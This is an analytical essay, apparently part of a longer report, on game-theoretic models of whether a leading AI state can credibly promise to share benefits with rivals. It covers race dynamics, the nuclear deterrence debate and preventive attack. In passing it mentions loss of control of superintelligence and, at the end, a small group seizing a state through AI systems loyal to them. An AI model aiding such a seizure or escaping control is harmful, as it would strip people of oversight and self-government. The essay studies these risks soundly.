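The game assumes that a penalty will still hurt when it is applied. The main reason to doubt this is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A signal has to show how the leader will behave, or shape its incentives, in a future where the leader is much more powerful than now.

Part of the problem is that a fixed penalty can become too small to deter default. Suppose the leader promises a 2% share of its AI income. The share is worth 100 at the time, and the penalty for defaulting is fixed at 120. If AI then makes the share worth 1,000, the leader gains 880 by defaulting. A penalty that grew with the leader's income would avoid this. So would a promise of a fixed sum, because the gain from defaulting would not grow, but the recipient would then miss out on most of the boom.

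Yoder explains that a rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever its intentions, because open hostility could provoke others into stopping its rise. Its good behaviour therefore reveals little about what it will do later. In the early 2000s, China had shown few signs of wanting to overturn the American-led order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to protect its growth. The United States hedged against China's rise without going to war. A recipient could be just as sceptical of an American record of generous AI sharing, particularly as cheap access might equally be a way to win customers.

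Yoder cautions against overstating the barrier. In formal models, cooperative signals usually remain informative enough to avert a full preventive war between states with compatible goals. But they often fail to prevent costly conflict short of war, which would include an AI race.

### The type shift problem

The recipient must also worry that a sincere leader will change. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and those already in office may come to want different things as they gain power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. They think rivals may assume the worst, because nobody in government has ever held as much power as a decisive strategic advantage would confer. Continuing diplomacy can help a little by giving the recipient new evidence about the leader's aims, but it doesn't help if the change comes after the recipient has lost its chance to act.

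Suppose the recipient is sure that the leader is restrained today, but thinks there is a probability p that it will have turned aggressive by the time the promise falls due. If the recipient waits, it expects to lose p × V_B. If it acts now, it loses c. It waits only if

p ≤ c/V_B

With c = 10 and V_B = 50, a recipient that would otherwise attack can tolerate a 20% chance that the leader will change. If it would otherwise race, and racing costs it only 5, the limit falls to 10%. If the leader hands over 5 in advance, when the recipient accepts the deal, the limit for a recipient that would otherwise attack rises to 30%.

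Patell and Guest apply this threshold to the pooling case, but it doesn't seem to belong there, because the penalty in that case already deters an aggressive leader. If the penalty is at least V_D, a restrained leader that turns aggressive still loses by breaking its promise, so the change doesn't harm the recipient. The recipient was relying on the penalty and had learned nothing about the leader's type.

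The threshold does apply when the penalty is too small and the recipient has to rely on its beliefs about the leader. The recipient must then count both its present doubts and the chance that the leader changes later. If it is 90% sure that the leader is restrained today and sees a 15% chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive, it faces a total risk of 23.5%, which is over the threshold even though neither risk alone would be. A 5% chance of a lasting turn to aggression at each election also adds up to about 23% after five elections, although a recipient that had been collecting payments in the meantime would have less left to lose.

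A change of government can also undermine a penalty that once looked sufficient. If a new government values withholding the share at 150, a penalty of 110 no longer deters it. The separating case is vulnerable even if that value does not rise. With r = 15 and a penalty of 112, a restrained leader makes the promise in good faith. If it later turns aggressive, it would be 12 worse off breaking the promise and 15 worse off keeping it, so it defaults. Only a penalty of at least 115, or V_D + r, would protect the recipient against that change.

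### Who would punish a dominant leader?

The penalty for breaking a public pledge or treaty is mostly what scholars call audience costs, the political damage a government suffers at home or abroad for going back on its word. Voters may see a leader who backs down from a threat as weak or incompetent. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would be as eager to punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Yoder adds that publics often care about looking tough and are more likely to punish concessions, and that experiments have found weaker audience costs for assurances than for threats, or none at all. With a promise to share benefits, voters would also be paying for what was shared, which gives them less reason to punish a government that breaks the promise.

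Foreign governments normally punish a state that cheats by refusing to cooperate with it, but Patell and Guest note that a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Allies could still object, because a government that breaks its word to one country may break it to another. But according to Yoder, their objections matter only if the leader values the alliance, the allies could credibly leave it, and they disapprove of the breach. American allies that feared China might be pleased to see the United States stop sharing benefits with it. If the United States had made the promise to many countries, breaking it to one would alarm the rest, but those that depended on American AI would find it hard to leave.

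Patell and Guest reply that a dominant leader would probably still lose something by breaking its promise. A United States that destroyed its reputation would have to rule as a tyrant instead of prospering as an admired country, and it might care about the difference even if it were dominant. They concede that this is probably not enough to make a promise credible by itself when the leader could gain so much by attacking. It might be enough for a smaller promise. If a dominant leader values its reputation at 5, that could be enough to make it keep a promise to share 3, but not 100. The recipient would then have to decide whether to give up its own programme for 3.

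## Models of repeated exchange: trading technology for restraint

In the signalling models, the penalty for cheating comes from voters, allies or a third party that holds a deposit. In a deal that runs for many years, the recipient can impose the penalty itself, by holding back its AI programme while benefits keep arriving and resuming work if they stop. Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if each side keeps it because the other could respond to a breach by ending cooperation, so it needs no court and does not depend on the leader being sincere.

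### Why small steps help

Suppose a year of the recipient's restraint is worth 3 to the leader, which gives up 2 in exchange. Skipping a transfer would save the leader 2 but lose it a net gain of 1 in every later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those lost gains are worth 9 to the leader, more than the 2 it would save, so it makes the transfer.

Now suppose that the leader instead pays 20 every tenth year. When a payment falls due, the recipient has already delivered ten years of restraint. The leader would save 20 by defaulting, and future cooperation is worth only about 16 to it, so it defaults. The average yearly payment is the same, but smaller, more frequent payments keep the leader's gain from defaulting below its loss. They also protect the leader, because a recipient that got a large sum in advance could keep the money and race anyway.

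The arrangement works only if neither side knows which exchange will be the last. If both knew that the deal would end with the tenth transfer, the leader would have no reason to make that transfer. The recipient would foresee this and stop holding back after the ninth, which would remove the leader's reason to make the ninth, and so on back to the start. The leader must also keep valuing the recipient's restraint. If its lead grew until a year of restraint was worth only 1 to it, it would stop giving up 2 in exchange.

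A long future can also make a deal harder to reach. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that when states expect an agreement to last, it is easier to enforce, but they bargain harder over its terms and may delay signing.

### A race in which the leader can share

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, applied this reasoning to an AI race between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they treat as a precedent. In their model, each state has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. Each period runs as follows:

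1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery takes either state over a certain threshold, that state has built transformative AI and the race is over. Nobody knows in advance where the threshold is. Each discovery that goes beyond everything known so far has the same chance of crossing it.
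4. If the race is still on, the state with more knowledge can give some of it to the other.

Each unit of knowledge yields a benefit in every later period. A state keeps the whole benefit if only it has the knowledge, and the two states split the benefit equally if both have it. The state that builds transformative AI first receives an extra gain in every later period, and the other suffers a loss. The recipient runs no risk of an accident with knowledge it gets from the leader, because the leader has already tested it. "Accident" here includes misuse and damage to international stability.

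Under the deal, the recipient does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the recipient does any research, both go back to racing permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the recipient gains because it receives technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader is experimenting.

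### Neither too close nor too far behind

In Stafford and Trager's main example, both states have a discount factor of 0.95. A period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. Each state's research exposes both states to an expected loss of 0.25 per period from accidents. A unit of knowledge yields 0.9 per period, the winner gains 1 per period, and the loser loses 4. The table shows what each side does and the chance of winning that these numbers would give the recipient in an open race.

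| How far the recipient is behind | Its chance of winning a race | What the recipient does | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | Breaks the deal | Keeps the deal |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | Keeps the deal | Breaks the deal |

A recipient that is one discovery behind has about a one-in-three chance of winning, and it prefers that gamble to certain defeat. When it is two discoveries behind, the gamble is no longer worth the cost of research and the extra accidents.

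The leader, by contrast, has less reason to share as the gap grows. When it shares a discovery, it gives up half of the benefit, or 0.45 per period forever, a stream worth 9. In return, it avoids the recipient's accidents and the risk of losing the race. That risk is large enough to make sharing worthwhile when the gap is two, but not when it is three or more, so at larger gaps the leader keeps its discoveries and accepts a race it will probably win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. With other numbers, sharing can work at more than one gap size, or at none if basic discoveries are valuable enough.

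A larger loss from losing the race can make the deal easier to keep. If the loss were only 1 per period instead of 4, the recipient would accept the deal at any distance, but the leader would break it at any distance because the smaller loss would not be enough to deter it.

The United States and China are hard to place in this table. Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead cannot be converted into a number of discoveries, and *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) questions whether knowledge can be treated as an amount, since knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for interpreting it. Stafford and Trager suggest two practical substitutes. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Under either rule, the recipient could check whether it had received something, but it could not tell whether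 the disclosure was complete.

### When the recipient gives up

A wide gap can also prevent a race if basic discoveries are worth little. In the main example, a recipient with no hope of winning would still do research, because a period of research would lower its payoff by 1.25, including the harm from its own accidents, but bring expected benefits worth 3.42. If a unit of knowledge yielded less than about 0.33 per period instead of 0.9, the losses would exceed the benefits, and a recipient that fell far enough behind would drop out. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

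This outcome is good for anyone worried about accidents but poor for the recipient, because the leader no longer has to offer anything. A large lead can therefore bring restraint without the benefits being shared.

The leader may still share, however large its lead, if accidents would do enough harm and the recipient would otherwise keep experimenting. It would be sharing to avoid the accidents, even if the recipient had no chance of overtaking it. Unlike most reasons for keeping a promise, this one doesn't weaken as the lead grows. But a dominant leader might prefer to stop the research by force or protect itself against the accidents, and the model includes neither option.

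### Why technology can work where cash fails

In an extension of the model, Stafford and Trager let the leader pay the recipient in money instead of technology. The recipient still does no research and now receives no technology, so it falls further behind with each discovery the leader makes. As a race becomes less threatening, the leader is willing to pay less.

Suppose the recipient would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. The leader could then stop sharing technology without consequences. A recipient that was four behind would know that the leader's next discovery might end the sharing, so it would start racing while it still had a chance. The leader, expecting this, would stop sharing when the gap was three, and the recipient would start racing earlier still. The same reasoning can repeat back to the start, so that neither side agrees to the deal.

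A lump sum avoids the problem of missed payments, but a recipient that has already been paid can resume the race. Shared technology solves both problems because it comes in instalments and keeps the recipient close enough to compete, which preserves what the bargaining models call bargaining power.

Technology is not always better than cash. Stafford and Trager find cases where both kinds of deal work and cases where only cash does. Cash deals tend to fail when discoveries come quickly, because the recipient can foresee when the payments will stop. When discoveries are slow, the payments may last long enough to satisfy the recipient, even if the next discovery would end them. Technology deals succeed where cash deals fail when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. Two governments that expected transformative AI within a year or two would find it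 harder to make either kind of deal work.

Access through an API resembles cash in this respect. Stafford and Trager mention it as another way to compensate the recipient, which can use the technology without learning how it works. A recipient that closed its own laboratories in exchange for API access would lose its ability to compete, and so could no longer make the leader continue the service. Older model weights and training methods would preserve more of that ability, if the leader agreed to share them. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* models two countries that divide their resources between production and arms. In this model, the leader may refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology, a category that includes AI.

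### Cheating in secret

In the basic model, each side can see what the other is doing. In each of two further extensions, Stafford and Trager make one side unable to monitor the other.

In the first, the recipient can do research secretly. Using discoveries beyond the level the leader has shared would expose the research, as would an accident. If the research goes well, the recipient may overtake the leader, and if it goes badly, the recipient still receives the leader's older discoveries. For some parameter values this makes cheating worthwhile, so the leader expects it and refuses to share. But the deal survives if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or if accidents are frequent or severe enough that secret research isn't worth the risk.

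In the second, the recipient can't see when the leader makes a discovery. The leader therefore shares one unit on a fixed schedule, say every five periods, and any missed delivery ends the deal. This can work when discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of producing transformative AI. But an honest leader might go a long time without a discovery and have nothing left to share. The recipient couldn't tell bad luck from cheating, and the race would resume.

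These results are encouraging, although neither extension makes both sides blind at once. Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader gains little by hiding discoveries if it can't turn them into products without revealing them. The leader could still use hidden discoveries to get closer to transformative AI, but the recipient has already conceded that race.

Newer work puts more weight on how quickly each side learns what the other has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can race or keep pace with progress in safety. Racing increases the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is moderate, the threat of permanent racing after a breach can keep both firms at a safe pace, but only if each firm's internal models become public soon enough, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before its rival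 reacts. When the risk is high enough, restraint holds regardless of the delay, and when it is low, no threat can sustain restraint.

Faster detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing. But as detection improves, each firm may be tempted to wait for its rival to stop first, which can destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once. That arrangement recovers only when detection becomes faster still.

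Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about a rival's capabilities can make a state more cautious if it discovers that it is far ahead or far behind. Two states that discover they are close, however, may cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information makes a race safer unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous. The openness that a sharing deal needs could therefore increase the danger if both governments believed the race was highly decisive.

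### Would states hold back without a share?

A recipient might not need to be paid if it feared the race as much as the leader did. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give a simple condition for this. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of winning, which is less than one half. Each country then prefers to accelerate whatever the other does if

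(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The countries race if the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between winning and losing, outweighs the added danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate even though both would be better off if neither did. With invented values of A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10, the left side is 16 and they race. If c were 20, each would accelerate only if it expected the other to.

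In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence belongs in the second category, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt two assumptions from people who favour racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and put survival first. If both are true, they reason, a state that races invites an attack from its rivals. It may also lose control of the system. Even if it succeeds, whoever runs the system could overthrow the state's political institutions. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

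Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do so. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. They doubt that promises backed by penalties would work, because no realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

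Some AI executives describe their own situation in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

The two models disagree mostly about how large the shared danger is compared with the prize. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a state would race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States regards domination by China as at least as bad as losing control, it will race. Mutual restraint can work only if both governments fear even a race they win and have some confidence in each other.

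Repetition can also help in Abraham and colleagues' model. In the repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until then each country earns a return on its ordinary AI programme. If a normal pace brings better returns than mutual acceleration, the threat of a permanent race can support restraint. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds of ordinary returns remain. The countries can expect 49 more rounds when AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in each one, but only four when the chance is 20%.

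In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition. In Root's first model, the United States and China would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that come with an AGI breakthrough. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology. Stafford and Trager leave sabotage and attack out of their model, so the recipient can respond to a breach only by racing. That makes their sharing deal look safer than it might be between two states that could cripple each other's data centres.

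### After the last discovery

The exchange in Stafford and Trager's model stops when transformative AI arrives. The leader does not share it, and neither side can act afterwards. The model therefore gives reason to expect sharing before the leader gains a decisive lead, but not after. If the leader had promised the recipient part of the later gains and then kept them, the recipient could not respond by resuming the race, because the race would be over.

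The recipient may still do reasonably well. In the main example, the leader makes ten discoveries on average, and the tenth is transformative AI. The recipient would receive the other nine, worth a total of 4.05 per period, which roughly offsets the 4 per period it loses by coming second. But this assumes it can keep using those nine discoveries. A leader with a decisive advantage might be able to take the benefits away, for instance by shutting the recipient out of markets or disabling its computers.

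The deal also depends on neither side being able to tell when transformative AI is about to arrive. In the example, transformative AI has a 4% chance of arriving in any period under the deal, however long the deal has lasted, so the recipient never has a special reason to abandon it. If both sides could tell that the next discovery would be decisive, the leader would have no reason to share anything more, and the recipient would want to race at once. A recipient that could attack might do so, since one discovery could shift power enough to meet Powell's condition for war.

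Katzke and Futerman avoid the problem by having both states give up superintelligence, so there is no winner to owe a share. In Abraham and colleagues' model there is a winner, and a promise to share could in principle prevent the race. Using the invented values above, suppose each country promised to give the other 20 of its 100 if it won. The winner would keep 80 and the loser would have 40, so the difference between them would fall from 80 to 40. The left side of the condition would drop from 16 to 8, below the cost of 10, and neither country would want to accelerate if the other held back. But the loser would receive the 20 only after AGI had arrived, when this game too is over.

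## Strategic assessments: would a large lead free the leader to break its word?

In the models, promises to share are least likely to survive under two assumptions: that nobody can punish the leader for breaking its word once power has shifted, and that the leader gains by keeping everything for itself. The first assumption depends largely on whether AI can neutralize nuclear weapons, which let even a poor state do unbearable harm to a rich one. The second depends on what an enormously rich state would still want.

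*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, makes the first assumption in its strongest form. It assumes that whoever builds AGI dominates the other side in every domain, and that the loser has no credible second strike (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Fearon, whose 1995 model showed how an expected shift in power can prevent a deal, doubts that AI will shift military power that far.

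### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

To escape retaliation, a leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or intercept them in flight. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might help destroy them. Autonomous weapons could knock out command centres and the nuclear weapons themselves very quickly, and AI-based intelligence could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, and quotes Aschenbrenner's view that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts also worry about a missile defence that lets nothing through.

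Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made an influential version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a state with a monopoly on the most powerful AI could reshape world affairs as it liked. According to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they also forecast that great powers, fearing for their survival, would stop a rival from racing to superintelligence, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes. On this view, a decisive lead would free the leader from its promises, but other states might never let it gain one.

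Fearon sets out the opposing case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. To use invented numbers, suppose a state has 300 separately hidden warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three warheads would survive, and the attacker would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all.

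The defender can make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, or by hiding weapons in the oceans or even inside the attacker's own country. Fearon thinks a cyberattack on the defender's command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, and the defender can reduce the risk by cutting those systems off from outside networks.

Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles and weapons launched from orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop a bomb smuggled in a shipment or carried by an uncrewed submarine. Worries about American missile defence seem to have already contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

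Fearon admits to having no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, but thinks policy debate becomes impossible once AI is assumed to have any power consistent with the laws of physics. A more practical worry is that a leader might strike before a defender has time to build decoys and hide weapons. But the leader would need time too, because even a brilliant weapon design has to go through factories, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. Patell and Guest also cite work by Coates, who concludes that AI is unlikely to provide a decisive advantage because the technical conditions for one are so demanding.

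A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* helps to show how confident an attacker would need to be. In an ordinary nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is greater than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the upfront cost of trying. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. If the strike is 99% likely to succeed, the prize need only exceed about 20. At 90% it must exceed 122, and at 50% it must exceed 1,020. A leader that stood to gain 100 should therefore attack at 99% but not at 90%. If Fearon is right that nobody could test such a plan, the leader would struggle to know which of those two situations it was in.

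### What nuclear weapons can protect

North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon sees little sign that America's far larger forces have helped the United States coerce the Kim regime. Before nuclear weapons, size and strength mattered most in a conflict between major powers. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can hold out if it cares more about the outcome.

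Fearon claims that superior weapons and wealth would not let the leader take control of a nuclear-armed state by force. If so, the recipient's survival is more secure than its share of the benefits. A government might risk nuclear war to prevent its own overthrow, but hardly over a late payment or a second-rate model. If the leader owed 2% of its AI income and stopped paying, a nuclear threat would not be believable. The leader could also be rich and self-sufficient enough to ignore the recipient's complaints.

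Nuclear weapons can help indirectly, though. If the recipient can count on surviving, it has less to lose by trusting the leader and less reason to attack first. It also remains an independent country that can restrict trade or resume its own AI programme if the leader defaults. A decisive advantage was supposed to remove these ordinary penalties. Nuclear weapons don't change how much the penalties would hurt the leader, which depends on what it still needs from other countries.

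Most countries that might be promised a share have no nuclear weapons, and those without a nuclear-armed ally would get none of this protection. Fearon accepts that early users of AI could gain a real advantage in wars against non-nuclear states, or over territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. But better surveillance and targeting may help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves to advance. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more broadly that even a perfect intelligence would rarely win easily, because opposing armies adapt.

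### Leaders act on what they believe

Even if AI cannot defeat nuclear deterrence, a government may act on the belief that it can. Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders could plausibly feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

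Some evidence for this comes from RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is what we would expect if Mueller is right, but it doesn't prove that the belief led to the recommendations, and an exercise carries none of the risks of a real decision.

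Chinese leaders do not currently seem to hold such alarming beliefs. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, found little public evidence that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat that called for extreme measures. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let the United States get there first, copy the results through espionage and make better use of them. A government with that plan is easy to reassure but hard to persuade to hold back in exchange for promised benefits, because it expects to obtain much of the technology without a deal.

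Mueller divides the ways of preventing an attack on AI development into three groups: protecting the targets, threatening retaliation, and what Mueller calls "reassure and reward". Benefit sharing belongs to the third because it aims to make peace more attractive. Other examples include joint research by American and Chinese firms and openness about American intentions. Mueller thinks this approach may work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least for now.

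Rewards also raise problems of trust. Governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so if a leader races hard while promising to share, they will probably judge it by the racing. A leader can also stop a mutually beneficial exchange, or its goals can change. Mueller therefore expects rewards to work best when they continue over time, depend on good behaviour, and are part of an agreement that each side has little reason to break. Small, regular transfers fit these conditions better than one large transfer after the race.

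Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate how much military power AI will bring if its rival is already nervous. This may be awkward for a leader that is offering a share of its future gains, because predicting larger gains makes the promise more attractive but also makes the lead more frightening. The leader also has limited control over the message, since AI companies talk up the technology to attract investment.

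### An attack to keep a monopoly

The bargaining models focus on a recipient that attacks before it falls too far behind. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for judging how likely such attacks are. After considering three scenarios, they concluded that war was unlikely, but judged that a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

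A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the four factors on which the analysis rests:

- what kind of shift in power a state expects
- how well an attack or other preventive action would work
- what it would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, including a rival that will make excessive demands once it is stronger

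The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first mover's advantage will last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because states that are behind have time to catch up. A promise to share mostly affects the fourth factor. It could persuade the recipient that the leader will not make intolerable demands later, but it does little to change the shift in power.

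The low probability of war is reassuring for everyone, but it also weakens the recipient's bargaining position. If attacking is a poor option for the recipient, the leader can satisfy it with a smaller share, or might offer none. The recipient's other option is to keep racing.

The finding about monopolies is more troubling for a long-term deal. In the models of repeated exchange, the recipient responds to a default by restarting its AI programme. A leader that already had AGI might see this as a threat to its monopoly and attack the programme. The recipient would then lose its main way of punishing the leader and might face worse than a missed payment. Expecting this, it might tolerate the default. Mueller also notes that preventive attack could appeal to a state determined to keep the advantage AGI had given it.

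A recipient could reduce this risk by making its AI industry harder to destroy, for example by spreading its data centres over many sites. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States likewise strengthen its AI industry against attack and learn to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of staking its security on winning the race. The same measures would help a recipient preserve its bargaining power. But a recipient that has agreed to stop frontier development may struggle to convince the leader that its protected data centres are meant only to enforce the deal.

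### How doubt about the lead helps a promise

A promise does not have to hold in the worst case if the recipient thinks that case is unlikely. Together, the doubts that Patell and Guest list can make a harmful default seem much less likely.

In the earlier example, where China valued the promised share at 100 and its own AI programme at 60, it should accept the deal if it puts the chance of default below 40%. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and an 80% chance that the United States would then default. The overall chance of default is about 34%, so China should accept. If China became certain that a decisive advantage was possible, the chance of default would rise to 56% and it should refuse.

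Such doubts may not last, because China will learn more about what a large lead can do as AI advances. A promise that seemed safe at signing may look reckless three years later, and China would then want to restart its programme. The doubts may also be linked, since the officials who believe that AI brings dominance may be the same ones who expect the United States to get it and abuse it.

Uncertainty over who will lead can help too. Two countries with similar chances of winning might each promise the other a share, as people buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down. Each would gain some protection against losing, and neither would have to admit it was behind. But once the winner was known, it would have the same reason to break its promise as any other leader.

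The lead may also be short. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage fleeting. If the leader owed payments for ten years but could escape punishment for only three of them, a recipient that then regained its bargaining power might lose only those three years' payments. But the recipient was supposed to stop its own frontier work in exchange for the payments, and if it keeps that promise completely, it gives up one of the main ways of catching up. The lead would be more likely to stay temporary if the recipient paused the work but kept its engineers and computers together.

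Uncertainty can also be dangerous. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, and tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger. Rendall and colleagues warn that both might enter a war expecting to win. Kreps, in another chapter of the RAND volume, considers a long period of ambiguity before AGI the main danger and argues that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. So although uncertainty makes a promise easier to accept, it may also make it harder for two governments to agree on what the promise is worth.

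### Does generosity become cheap?

The arguments so far assume that the leader wants to keep the promised share. A more hopeful argument is that a sufficiently rich leader would hardly miss it. Rendall and colleagues cite the engineer Eric Drexler, among others, on the idea that AI-driven growth could largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. If a leader's output grows a hundredfold and it gives away 10%, it still has 90 times its old total. Few governments would risk a war, or even much ill will, to have 100 times as much instead of 90.

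How much a gift hurts the leader after its wealth grows depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If every extra dollar is worth as much to the leader as the last, giving away 10% hurts a hundred times more after hundredfold growth. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same, it hurts as much as before. If each doubling is worth half as much as the previous one, it hurts a hundredth as much. A fixed sum becomes easier to give in the second and third cases, so it is a safer promise than a percentage.

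Once growth has made the promised share larger than a fixed fine, the fine cannot deter default, however little the leader needs the money. Reputation may be a more lasting deterrent. If the leader still cares as much about being admired, and the share has become easy to give up, that concern might be enough to make it pay.

Growth also reduces how much the leader must care about the other country to be willing to share. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to either country's welfare, and both start with wealth of 1. If the leader gave away 10% at that point, it would lose slightly more welfare than the recipient gained, so it would be willing to give only if it cared about the recipient's welfare more than its own. If the leader's wealth grew to 100 while the recipient's stayed at 1, giving away 10% would raise the recipient's wealth from 1 to 11. The leader would then prefer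 giving 10 to giving nothing as long as it cared about the recipient's welfare at least 4.4% as much as its own.

The first objection is that states also care about their position relative to others. In the example, giving away 10% reduces the leader's advantage in output from 100:1 to about 8:1. A leader that owes its security to an overwhelming advantage might consider this dangerous, even though its people would barely notice the difference in their standard of living. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons make relative wealth matter less for survival, the leader could worry less about this. But it might still want to stay far ahead for prestige, or because of disputes over places such as Taiwan. Growth also doesn't make everything plentiful, since only one country can be the most powerful. Rendall and colleagues also cite Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance*, which argues that AI cannot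 end scarcity.

Rulers can also change, which is the type shift problem again. The 4.4% goodwill needed may be modest, but a government that sees the recipient as an enemy has none, and may think making it richer is harmful in itself. AI could also change who rules. Fearon cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a few people could seize a state using AI systems loyal to them. The recipient would then depend on the generosity of people who had never promised it anything.

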